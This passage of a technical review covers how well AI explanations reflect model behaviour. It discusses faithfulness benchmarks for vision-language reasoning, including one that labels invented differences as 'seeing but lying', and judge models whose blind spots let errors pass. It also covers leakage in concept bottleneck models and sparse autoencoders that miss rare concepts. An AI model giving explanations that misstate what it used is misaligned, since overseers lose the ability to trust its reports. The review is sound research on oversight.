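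In the first row, 39 of the 44 failures are classed as perception errors, but perfect perception would not have removed all 39, because a puzzle with a misread grid counts as a perception error even if the model would have missed the rule anyway. As perception errors on Mini-ARC fell, reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, and the model still solved only about half of the puzzles it perceived correctly. If the misread puzzles are no harder than the rest, perfect perception would bring success to roughly 50%.

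In the ACRE rows, we can compare the two ways of removing perception errors. Counting only the puzzles that LLaVA-1.5 perceived correctly gives 67% to 72%, and supplying GPT-4o's descriptions gives 82%. The lower figures come from 18 and 25 puzzles, so the difference could be due to chance.

None of these labels measures unfaithfulness. They rest on the assumption that the written reasoning shows what the model perceived, and a correct answer counts as a success regardless of the reasoning.

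The shares probably don't carry over to current models either, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and LLaVA-1.5 from 2023. In the grid-copying tests described earlier, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro copied 12×12 grids without error, so misread cells should explain few of their failures on small grids. A preference for text may still remain. CrossMath, a 2026 test, presents the same problem as text, as an image or as both, and *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* (2026) cites it as evidence that vision-language models may reason better from the text.

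### When the answer stops depending on the image

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) ran the control missing from the puzzle study, but on a different task. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, they asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects of a given color in simple drawn scenes. They blocked the model's attention to the image while it wrote its step-by-step answer and measured how much accuracy fell.

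Blocking the image did not change accuracy when the prompt listed every object's color, shape and position. When the list left out the colors, or was replaced with unrelated text of the same length, blocking the image early in the answer reduced accuracy at least as much as it did with no text. So the full list helped because of the information it contained rather than the added length.

The model's own words had a similar effect. Before the model named the relevant colors, blocking the image lowered its accuracy, and replacing its stored image data with data from a recolored scene shifted its answers toward that scene's count. After it named the colors, neither intervention had a clear effect.

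This is encouraging for an overseer because it suggests that a model may work from the visual facts it has written down. But the model's answer may also have been fixed by the time it named the colors, and Osaka and colleagues do not claim to distinguish between these explanations. They add that an unchanged average does not prove the model made no use of the image, since individual answers can change in both directions and other routes inside the model can compensate.

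The visible text also doesn't fully determine what the model relies on. Osaka and colleagues had the model continue from the same first 64 tokens, either with or without access to the image while it processed the question. Blocking the image from token 65 onward then lowered its score by 6 points if it had had that earlier access and by 14 if it hadn't. With another set of openings, the drops were 16 and 36 points.

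These results limit what an evaluator can learn by supplying a model's perception. A model with a full description in its prompt may reason mainly from the text. Even if its explanations are faithful in that case, they may be unfaithful when it has to read the image itself.

### Taking the image away

*How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* goes further and never shows the image to the model that answers the questions. In its Vision-Stripping Test, the same text-only model, Qwen3-8B, answers the same questions each time, and only the text it receives about the image changes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks: MMMU (college-level problems), MMMU-Pro Vision (a harder version) and ChartQA (questions about charts).

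| Information from the image | MMMU | MMMU-Pro Vision | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 21.0 | 1.0 |
| Printed text only | 44.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Printed text, layout, tables and formulas | 50.2 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| General caption | 55.4 | 34.0 | 21.0 |
| Caption written for the question | 51.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Evidence gathered over several steps | 63.0 | 45.0 | 33.0 |
| Small vision-language model answering directly | 48.3 | 24.6 | 40.0 |

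The first row is the floor, in the sense used earlier. On MMMU it is so high that a correct answer is weak evidence that a model perceived anything, while on ChartQA it is close to zero. Larger models have this problem too. The same paper cites a 2026 evaluation in which Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 858 of 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly without the images.

The ChartQA column also shows why a description is not the same as correct perception. The small model in the last row, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, also wrote the captions and gathered the evidence. It scored 40% when it answered directly, while a larger text-only model working from the best of that evidence scored 33%. The difference is within the uncertainty of samples this small, but the text may have lost some of what the image showed. An evaluator who treated such a description as complete would blame the solver for missing facts it never received.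 Descriptions are safer when they come from the program that drew the image or from people who checked it.

Another reason for caution about the rise from 46.2% to 63.0% on MMMU is that part of it may come from the choice of questions. The widths of the published uncertainty intervals imply about 500 questions for the lower figure and 100 for the higher one.

### Facts stated and facts used

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) leaves perception to the model and scores what it does with the facts it states. The test uses 788 responses to math problems whose figures contain essential information that the text omits. For each problem, another model, Gemini-3-Flash, lists the key facts that a solver must read from the figure. It then checks every response for two things:

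perception coverage = Pr(the response states a key fact correctly)

faithful use = Pr(the derivation relies on the fact | the response states it correctly).

A fact counts as used only if a step leading to the answer relies on it with the same value and no later step contradicts it. Multiplying the two indicators gives the share of key facts that a response both states and uses. For Vision-SR1-7B, this share is 0.746 × 0.494 = 36.9%.

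| Model | Facts stated (%) | Stated facts used (%) | Stated and used (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-SR1-7B | 74.6 | 49.4 | 36.9 | 41.8 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 70.2 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2 | 63.3 | 41.3 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with VPPO training | 65.1 | 62.9 | 40.9 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Faithful-MR1 training | 61.3 | 66.7 | 40.9 | 45.1 |

Vision-SR1-7B ranks first for stating visual facts correctly but last when the derivation must also use them. An evaluator who counted only correct visual statements would therefore prefer it to Vision-R1-7B, which ranks higher on the combined measure. The top three products differ by less than half a point, so they do not support a ranking among those models.

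*Faithful-MR1* concludes that answer accuracy depends more directly on faithful use than on perception. The table only weakly supports this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training has the second-highest faithful use but by far the lowest accuracy. Across all five rows, the correlation between faithful use and accuracy is slightly negative (about −0.16).

A response can also score low on faithful use without being unfaithful. It may mention an angle it never needs, which doesn't misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Longer responses have more room for such unneeded facts, and Vision-SR1-7B's responses averaged 597 tokens, compared with 325 for the model with Faithful-MR1 training. It is more serious when a response states one value and calculates with another, as Vision-SR1-7B did in one problem when it gave an angle as 55° and then used 125°. Even then, the score only compares parts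 of the text and doesn't test which value the model's computation depended on.

The indicators also do not detect the omission that matters most for oversight, which is when a model uses a fact without stating it. Such a fact lowers perception coverage and is not counted in faithful use, so the score cannot distinguish it from a fact the model failed to see.

Mistakes can also be hard to classify as errors of perception or of use. In one problem, a sector of a circle with an angle of 120° and a radius of 6 rolls up into a cone. The VPPO-trained model wrote that the angle at the cone's vertex was 120° and got the wrong height. Gemini-3-Flash counted the angle as correctly stated but wrongly used. Someone else could reasonably say that the model misread what the label referred to, which would make this a perception error and remove it from the faithful-use score.

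### When noticing a difference is not enough

*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng et al., 2026) asked models to compare two nearly identical photographs, with differences such as a recolored, removed or shifted object. On pairs with two to five differences, GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% for detecting differences but 58.3% for faithful reasoning, a pattern the paper calls "seeing but lying".

The paper's main text defines the detection score as whether the model notices any difference at all, but the appendix defines it as how close the model's count is to the true count. Under the appendix's formulas, the score could never be lower than the share of exactly correct counts. It is lower for 5 of the 12 models, so the main text's definition seems more likely. Under either definition, a model can score well without identifying what changed.

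The faithfulness score is the share of the model's claimed differences that match real ones. Lv and colleagues first asked the model how many differences there were, then included its answer in the next prompt, which asked it to find them. Suppose a pair has four differences and the model has detected two. Without a number in the prompt, it might list only those two and score 100%. If the prompt says there are four, it may add two wrong guesses, which would lower its score to 50%.

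That would account for much of the gap. GLM-4.5V identified only 55.9% of the changes by type and 57.2% by object, close to its faithfulness score of 58.3%. Its perception was incomplete, and the prompt encouraged it to fill in the rest. Invented differences still count against the model, but the 92.5% does not measure what it saw and then misreported.

Another test in the benchmark asks about the same pair of pictures twice, once whether they are the same and once whether they are different. A model that says yes both times has contradicted itself. GPT-4o did this on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones. Worse perception can make a model look more consistent, however. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 23.0% on easy pairs to 12.2% on hard ones, but only because it noticed fewer differences and called 90.1% of the hard pairs identical, compared with 76.0% of the easy ones.

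### Checking each visual statement

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, score a chain of thought sentence by sentence. A judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, sees the image and the chain, and first describes the image for itself. It then labels each sentence as perception or reasoning and marks the perception sentences that the image does not support:

unfaithful perception rate = unsupported perception sentences / all perception sentences.

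"Unfaithful" here means only that a sentence contradicts the image. If a model misreads a 7 as a 1 and calculates with 1, its written reasoning is unfaithful in this sense, even though it accurately reports how the model reached its answer.

For ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason about images, the rate ranged from 8.4% to 22.0% across three benchmarks. Two authors labeled 300 chains by hand to check the judge. The judge's counts of perception sentences per chain correlated closely with theirs (0.93), but its counts of unsupported sentences correlated less closely (0.69). On science questions from one source, the correlation for unsupported sentences was only 0.56.

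These correlations compare totals. If the judge and a person each mark one sentence in a chain, their totals match even if they marked different sentences. The check therefore supports using the rate to compare groups of chains more than it supports the verdict on any single sentence.

Uppaal and colleagues also had models rewrite the 5,532 sentences that a detector flagged, and 60% passed within three attempts. The encoder stayed the same, but these passes don't show that it had preserved the relevant facts, because the prompt told the model that its sentence was wrong. A model told that it was wrong to mention a dog can remove the dog without using the image again.

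### Answers that barely react to the image

A correct visual statement may still play no part in the answer. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tests this by blurring the part of the image that the question asks about. The visual sensitivity index compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after the blur:

VSI = KL(p(answer | image, question) ‖ p(answer | blurred image, question)),

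where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and equals zero when they are identical. If the blur lowers a model's probability of answering yes from 99% to 95%, the index is about 0.025. Zhang calls anything below 0.05 insensitive.

Across six models and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of the questions were insensitive. In a test of Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the whole image left only about 6% insensitive, so that model does use the image in general. But it often fails to react to the region that the question is about.

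Zhang then trained probes on each model's vision encoder, using 83 insensitive questions. The probes could tell blurred images from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second rate from the first and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 between what the encoder represents and what the model outputs.

The size of that gap is misleading. A probe that guessed at random would be right half the time and would still produce a gap of 0.39 to 0.48. Detecting blur is also much easier than reading the blurred content, so the probes do not show that the encoder preserved the fact in question. An unchanged answer may also be justified, as in the earlier blurring test on RePOPE. On POPE, which asks the same kind of question, Qwen3-VL-8B answered about 90% of its least sensitive questions correctly.

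The index is more useful when the model also explains its answer. If a model writes that it answered yes because of the spoon beside the plate, and hiding the spoon doesn't change the answer, the evaluator has some reason to doubt the explanation even though the spoon is there. Zhang measured only answers given without a chain of thought, so the evaluator would have to repeat the test with the reasoning included.

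### Judges that share the model's blind spots

*Journey Before Destination* uses a vision-language model as judge, which may misread the same details as the model it grades. Suppose a model makes 100 visual statements, 20 of them false. A judge that catches 80% of false statements flags 16. If the judge misreads the image in the same way for 10 of the 20, it accepts those 10 and flags only 8 of the others. A second model whose 20 false statements come from misreadings the judge doesn't share would still have 16 flagged, and would look twice as unreliable.

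Zhang's results suggest that such overlap is common. Models tended to be insensitive on the same questions. The average rank correlation was 0.40 between pairs of models (0 means no relation, 1 means the same order) and still 0.37 between models from different families. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since any model can easily guess the answers to some questions. But Zhang also shows six questions that Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B all answered wrongly, each with more than 99% confidence and almost no reaction to the blur. A panel with these three models as judges would probably have missed the mistakes.

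The two Claude models used in the rewriting experiment by Uppaal and colleagues may also share errors. The detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 97.8 out of 100 at finding unsupported sentences when judged against labels from Claude 4 Sonnet. Both models matched people much less well, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.69, though these are not directly comparable with the detection score. Rewriting the output of a model called OpenVLThinker until it passed the detector cut its unfaithful perception rate, as measured by Claude 4 Sonnet, from 11.8% to 2.3%, while its answer accuracy fell from 50.7% to 47.7%.

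A judge's blind spots matter more when it relies on its own reading of the image. In SPD-Faith Bench, the judge is GPT-4o, which found fewer than half of the differences when tested on the benchmark. As the judge, however, it also receives human-checked descriptions of the true differences, so it can compare text with text. In *Faithful-MR1*, Gemini-3-Flash lists the facts in the figure, and any fact it misses is left out of every model's score. The judge in *Journey Before Destination* has only the image and its own description of it, so it is the most exposed of the three to perception errors.

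Evaluators can test for this by inserting false visual statements into correct chains and counting how many the judge catches, particularly for small or easily confused details. They can also apply Zhang's test to the judge by blurring the relevant region and checking whether the verdict changes. When people check a sample by hand, they should include statements the judge accepted, because a shared blind spot will not show up among the ones it rejected.

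## What can an explanation built from a fixed list of concepts express?

An explanation built from a fixed list of concepts can express only which of those concepts are present, whereas a free-form description can cover anything there are words for. Concept bottleneck models score each concept on such a list and predict the class from those scores alone. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that some software pipelines now use the same design beyond images, with a language model answering a fixed set of questions and a rule turning the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action.

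Training such a model normally requires data with concept labels, which are scarce. The post-hoc version starts from an existing model. Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues describe the steps in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. Engineers remove the model's final classifier and freeze the rest, called the backbone. They add a projection that turns the backbone's activations into one score per concept, then train a new classifier on those scores. If the concept list isn't expressive enough, they can add a residual layer, which lets the classifier use information outside the list.

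The new classifier replaces the old one, so the explanations describe the new model's decisions and do not show how the original model decided, even though the two share a backbone.

### Two species with one description

Suppose four bird species are equally common and the list has two concepts.

| Species | Black wings | Red bill |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no |
| B | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes |
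| D | no | yes |

Species A has glossy wings and species B has dull ones, but the list has no entry for gloss. A classifier that receives only these yes-or-no values can always identify C and D but has to guess between A and B. Its accuracy is therefore at most 2/4 × 1 + 2/4 × 1/2 = 75%. A better wing detector cannot raise this limit, but adding "glossy wings" to the list would raise it to 100%.

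Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the general condition. A list is complete for a task when

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0,

where X is the image, C the true concept values and Y the correct class. In the example the quantity is half a bit, because half of the birds leave one yes-or-no question open.

The formula resembles the completeness condition for chains of thought, but it concerns the correct class rather than the model's answer. A list can therefore be incomplete for the task even when the explanation is complete for the decision. If the classifier uses only the two listed values, an overseer who sees them has all the information about the bird that the classifier used.

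### How information gets past the list

Many models pass on graded scores instead of yes-or-no values, which allows the leakage mentioned in the opening section. Suppose the wing detector gives glossy black wings a score of 0.95 and dull ones 0.75. The classifier can learn that a score above 0.85 means species A. It then identifies all four species and exceeds the ceiling by 25 points. The overseer still reads "black wings, no red bill" for both A and B, which doesn't explain how the model distinguished them.

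Rounding the scores to ones and zeros prevents that leak. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this step as an ad hoc information bottleneck. But yes-or-no values can also leak information. If the detector and the classifier learn together, the detector may start marking dull wings as "not black". Species B is then the only species with two "no" values, and the model again identifies all four species, with one of the eight entries in the table wrong. Training the two parts separately doesn't reward this error, because the detector learns only from concept labels and the classifier only from true concept values.

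Separate training can greatly reduce accuracy when the list is short. Espinosa Zarlenga used 22 of the 312 concepts in CUB, a bird dataset, to classify species. A model with separately trained parts was right 47.61% of the time. Some of its errors came from misdetected concepts, so this figure is not the highest accuracy the 22 concepts allow. A hybrid model, which added 500 unnamed activations to the 22 concepts, reached 73.31%.

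After Espinosa Zarlenga corrected several of the hybrid's concepts by hand, the hybrid also scored higher than the other model did with all 22 concepts set to their true values. The other model's score is an estimate of the concept ceiling, and Espinosa Zarlenga interprets the hybrid's higher score as a likely sign of leakage. Concept accuracy did not indicate any leakage, since the AUROC for detecting the concepts was 0.937 for the hybrid and 0.939 for the other model.

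### Why meaningless concepts can score well

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that a post-hoc model may not need meaningful concepts at all. Their argument concerns a projection filled with random numbers. Let a be the backbone's activation, a vector of d numbers. They make three assumptions:

- The activations vary in only m independent directions, so a = Uz, where U is fixed and z is a vector of m numbers.
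- The original classifier is linear up to its final step, which converts scores into probabilities.
- The concept scores are c = σ(Pa), where P has K rows of random numbers, K is at least m, and σ is a function that can be undone.

Undoing σ gives σ⁻¹(c) = PUz. The random matrix P almost surely keeps the m directions distinct, so the pseudoinverse (PU)† recovers z, and

a = U(PU)†σ⁻¹(c).

A new classifier can therefore rebuild the activation from the meaningless scores and then do exactly what the original classifier did.

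For example, with m = 2, two random "concepts" could be c₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = z₁ − z₂. Neither stands for anything, but together they preserve all the information in z₁ and z₂, because z₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/3 and z₂ = (c₁ − 2c₂)/3. If the scores were rounded to ones and zeros, σ could not be inverted and the argument would fail.

Real activations are more likely to lie near a curved surface than in a flat subspace. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a random projection approximately preserves distances if K is large enough. The required K grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. Recovery is therefore plausible with far fewer concepts than activations, though it may require a nonlinear classifier.

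The argument proves only that a suitable classifier exists, so they also tested whether training produces one. They froze random projections of increasing size and trained a linear classifier on the scores. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of everyday objects), CUB, and Elements (artificial images of colored and textured shapes). On all four, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no concept layer as the number of random concepts grew. Models with real concepts did only marginally better than random projections of the same size.

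Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) identify a simpler form of the problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. If the projection and the classifier are both linear, they combine into a single matrix, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier on the backbone's activations. A very short list still limits the model, because K concepts give a combined matrix of rank at most K. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, such models scored above 85% whether the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. A linear classifier without concepts scored 91.3%.

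Adding a nonlinear step to the projection made the choice of list matter. The model then scored 85.5% with relevant concepts and about 60% with irrelevant ones, which is still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

Leakage can also enter through the labels. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, examined VLG-CBM, a method in which an object detector labels the training images, looking for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to that concept. They replaced the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", and the model still nearly matched the original network on CUB while using only one or two concepts per prediction. A concept marked present only in images of one species is almost a label for that species. When they had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy fell substantially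 for both real and random concepts.

*Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) uses random concepts as a sanity check for metrics, which should rate an explanation built from them as less faithful. Earlier metrics of the kind it examined failed this check.

### When the names do not fit the scores

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a projection faithful if it recovers the intended concepts on the task's images. This definition is narrower than the one given earlier, since it doesn't cover how the classifier uses the scores. They study two ways a projection can go wrong.

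One is a shift between datasets. Engineers often learn a concept such as "striped" from a separate collection of images, where stripes may look different. Ben-David and colleagues' theory of learning across datasets gives a bound:

task error ≤ error on the separate images + d̂/2 + a sampling term + λ.

Here λ is the combined error of the best single projection for both datasets, and d̂ measures how different the two sets are in the backbone's representation. The evaluator estimates d̂ by training a classifier to tell the sets apart and computing d̂ ≈ 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. The value of d̂ is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it makes no errors.

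The estimate is practical because it needs no concept labels for the task. Its correlation with the actual loss of accuracy was above 0.9 across pairs of Elements datasets. It was above 0.85 for CUB and Broden, a general collection of concept images, but two datasets allow only four pairings, so that result is weaker evidence. The formula soon becomes uninformative as a bound, because d̂/2 reaches 1, the largest possible error, when the sets are perfectly distinguishable. It is also of little use as a bound if no single projection works for both sets, because λ is then large. The formula is better used to rank candidate datasets.

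The other source is systematic error in machine-made labels. Let c* be the true label, c̃ the machine's label and ĉ the trained projection's score. For a linear projection with a matching loss function, training stops when ĉ − c̃ is uncorrelated with the activations. Since ĉ − c* = (ĉ − c̃) + (c̃ − c*), what remains of the true error signal is

E[(c̃(x) − c*(x)) f(x)],

where f(x) is the activation for image x. It vanishes if the labels are right, or if their errors have nothing to do with the activations. Labels that say "boat" whenever there is water fail on both counts. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure the size of the label errors and their correlation with each activation.

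Each class in Elements is defined by a shape, a color and a texture, so they could check the consequences by comparing the trained classifier with a fixed classifier that applies the true rule to the same concept scores.

| How the projection learned the concepts | Concepts right (%) | Trained classifier (%) | True rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
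| Several objects, at least one with it | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, even where the true rule did little better than guessing (about 3%). It had learned to use scores whose names were wrong.

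The concept accuracies can also be misleading. Grounding DINO, an object detector, rarely recognized these shapes. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so a projection that seldom predicts a concept is present can be right 85% of the time and still be useless for naming the object.

The correlation metric has a similar weakness. It averaged 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Schmalwasser and colleagues name Grounding DINO the preferred labeler by this criterion. But Grounding DINO had the worst result under the true rule. The differences between the averages are small, and the metric doesn't measure the size of the errors.

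On CUB, the errors of all three labelers correlated significantly with the activations across the 50 concepts tested, while random flips did not. Some of those errors may be mistakes by the people who made the reference labels. Skirzyński and colleagues describe CUB's annotations as noisy, partly missing and partly subjective, yet 72 of the 123 papers in their survey used the dataset.

### The case for leakage

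Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, and few people would accept 47.61% accuracy to get a clean explanation. On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information makes up for what the list lacks and stays separate from the part of the representation that changes when a person corrects a concept. To encourage this, the training loss includes the model's error when every concept is set to its true value.

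The hybrid model trained this way did respond to corrections. On average, 4.31 of its five largest weights for each species were also among the non-leaky model's five largest, close to the 4.45 shared by two training runs of the non-leaky model. Without the extra loss, the average was 2.01.

This is good evidence that the named concepts play a normal role in the hybrid. It doesn't show how much the 500 unnamed activations contribute, because many small weights can add up to a large influence. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the predictions of non-leaky models can't be fully explained either when the concept list is incomplete. But an explanation of a non-leaky classifier's answer can include everything the classifier used, even if the answer is wrong. The hybrid classifies birds more accurately, but an overseer can read less of what determines its answers.

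### Captions in place of a list

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list of concepts with captions. A frozen vision-language model writes several captions for each image, and a filter removes class names and broader category names. A text classifier then predicts the class from the captions alone.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | ImageNet |
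|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 96.4 | 81.1 | 76.9 | 93.7 | 84.2 | 73.9 |
| PS-CBM (concept list) | 89.8 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 83.0 | 97.9 | 74.0 |
| HybridCBM (list plus learned concepts) | 97.9 | 86.2 | 84.3 | 92.6 | 99.2 | 83.7 |

The methods use different vision models, so the table cannot isolate the effect of captions. Still, the result for flowers suggests that captions can reduce performance. Fine differences between petals may be hard to put into words, or the captioning model may not mention them.

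People can also edit the classifier's text. On the 20 most often misclassified classes of three datasets, adding one characteristic phrase for the correct class raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points (for example, from 41.7% to 55.5% on CUB). These gains show that the text affects the classifier's predictions, but they don't establish that the original captions were accurate.

Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction, and no pixels or hidden scores reach the classifier. But the text could still leak the class. The captioning model may recognize a species and describe its usual appearance, including a marking hidden in the photograph, which presents a guess as an observation. The model's habitual word choices could also reveal the class. The filter catches names but does not catch either of these leaks. The method also cannot explain an existing vision model, because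 it replaces that model with a new system.

They also extracted concepts from the trained text classifier and gave them to VLG-CBM, which raised its accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Since VLG-CBM also does well with "bird pizza", this gain is weak evidence that the concepts are better.

### Concepts taken from the model

De Santis and colleagues take their list of concepts from the network being explained. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring directions in the network's activations, and GPT-4.1 names each direction after comparing ten images that activate it strongly with ten that don't. GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 images per concept, and a new concept layer learns from those labels.

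To limit leakage, they compare methods at the same number of contributing concepts, defined as the average number needed to account for 95% of the total contribution to a class score. The table shows accuracy when this number is five.

| Accuracy (%) | CUB | Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| Concepts from the network | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
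| Best other concept method | 69.1 | 64.6 | 62.2 |

The network's own concepts recover much of the accuracy that other vocabularies lose, but their meanings are less certain. De Santis and colleagues treat each concept's name as a hypothesis, and some names look doubtful, such as terms for skin tone that appeared among the concepts for moles. In a separate test, GPT-4.1's labels agreed with CUB's human labels only 69% of the time, though the human labels are also unreliable.

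Leakage, where predictions use information the concepts don't name, also remains a problem. On CUB, real concepts beat random words when three to five contributed to a prediction, but the two did about equally well when ten or more contributed. Short explanations therefore leave less room for unnamed information, as well as being easier to read.

### Scores above the concept ceiling

An evaluator can estimate a concept ceiling by training a classifier on the true concept values and testing it on new cases. If the model under study scores higher, it has probably used information that the named concepts do not contain. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) bases a leakage score on this comparison. It orders the concepts from least to most correlated with the class, then trains one classifier on the true values of the first few and another on their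 predicted values. Any advantage for the predicted values counts as leakage. Starting with the least relevant concepts helps because they should predict almost nothing about the class.

An excess over the estimated ceiling suggests leakage but does not prove it, because the estimate will be too low if the classifier trained on true values is too simple or if the "true" labels contain mistakes. Direct estimates of the leaked information also depend on the classifier and the labels. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affected how stable their measure was, and they validated it mainly on synthetic data.

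A score below the ceiling does not rule out leakage. Suppose the ceiling is 75% and a model without leakage would score only 60% because its concept detectors are poor. Leakage could raise the score to 72%, which is still below the ceiling, so the comparison would miss it. On Elements, the comparison can never reveal leakage, because the listed concepts determine the class and the ceiling is therefore 100%.

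Park uses two tests that work in such cases. One trains the model on concept labels shuffled across images, which should reduce accuracy to chance. The other replaces the model's concept scores with the true values, which should raise the accuracy of a model that relies on the concepts. It did so for three of the four models Park tested, but sharply lowered the accuracy of the fourth, a label-free model that learns its concepts from CLIP's similarity scores. Part of such a drop may come from giving the classifier exact ones and zeros, which were absent from its training data, so the evaluator should first convert the true values to the scale used in training.

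## Which concepts does a sparse autoencoder leave out?

Like a concept bottleneck, a sparse autoencoder describes a model using a fixed list of concepts, but its entries are learned in training and people name them afterwards. The list tends to omit concepts that were rare in the autoencoder's training data, and it can merge or split common ones. These gaps do not normally limit the model itself (see the opening section).

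### Two budgets

The formula in the opening section described the decoder, which rebuilds an activation from the strengths of the latents. An encoder computes those strengths first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, using

z = ReLU(Wa + c)

â = Dz + b

loss = average of ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

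a, z, D and b are defined as before. W and c are the encoder's weights and offsets, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and â is the reconstruction. The direction of latent i is dᵢ, with length ‖dᵢ‖, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes active latents. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty and keep the same reconstruction by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

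The first budget is the width, the number of latents in the dictionary. The second is the number of latents active at once. Researchers call its average per token L0. Raising λ lowers L0 indirectly. TopK, a common alternative, sets the number directly by keeping only the k most strongly active latents. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

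The sparsity penalty alone can make a sparse autoencoder miss weak concepts. Suppose a concept is present with strength s, and a latent's direction has length 1 and points exactly along it. The activation z that minimizes (s − z)² + λz is s − λ/2, so the reconstructed concept is too weak. If s is below λ/2, the latent stays at zero.

### A concept between latents

If a concept points along (0.71, 0.71) and the nearest latent points along (1, 0), the angle between them is 45 degrees. The latent's best approximation of the concept is (0.71, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.71). The concept's squared length is 1 and the remainder's is 0.5, so the latent captures half of the concept's variance. In general, a latent at angle θ to a concept captures cos²θ of the concept's variance, which is 75% at 30 degrees and 25% at 60.

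If the dictionary also has a latent along (0, 1), the two latents together reproduce the concept exactly, but no single latent represents it. Templeton and colleagues give a similar example: latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### Rare concepts

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. A missing latent therefore does not show that the model lacks the concept.

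Their search may have missed a few latents. For each concept, they took the five most active latents on the last token of its name, had Claude describe them, and asked a person whether any description centered on the concept. They would have missed a borough's latent that ranked sixth or was active on a different word.

In the same search for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents, so its threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

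Autoencoders also favor frequent concepts in tests where the true concepts are known. Shi and colleagues describe training autoencoders with 3,200 latents on artificial activations built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, two widely used designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. When all directions were equally common, the same designs explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right concepts.

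In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried more relevant data instead of a wider dictionary. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a web corpus. They then used the retrieved tokens to further train a general autoencoder with 16,384 latents for Gemma-2b, a small language model. They counted a token as covered if it was among the ten that at least one latent promoted most strongly in the model's output. The specialized autoencoder covered clearly more of the rare physics tokens than one trained further on the whole corpus. This measure is imperfect because a latent can promote a word without responding reliably to the concept.

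They also tried a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

tilted loss = (1/t) log(average of e^(t × loss)).

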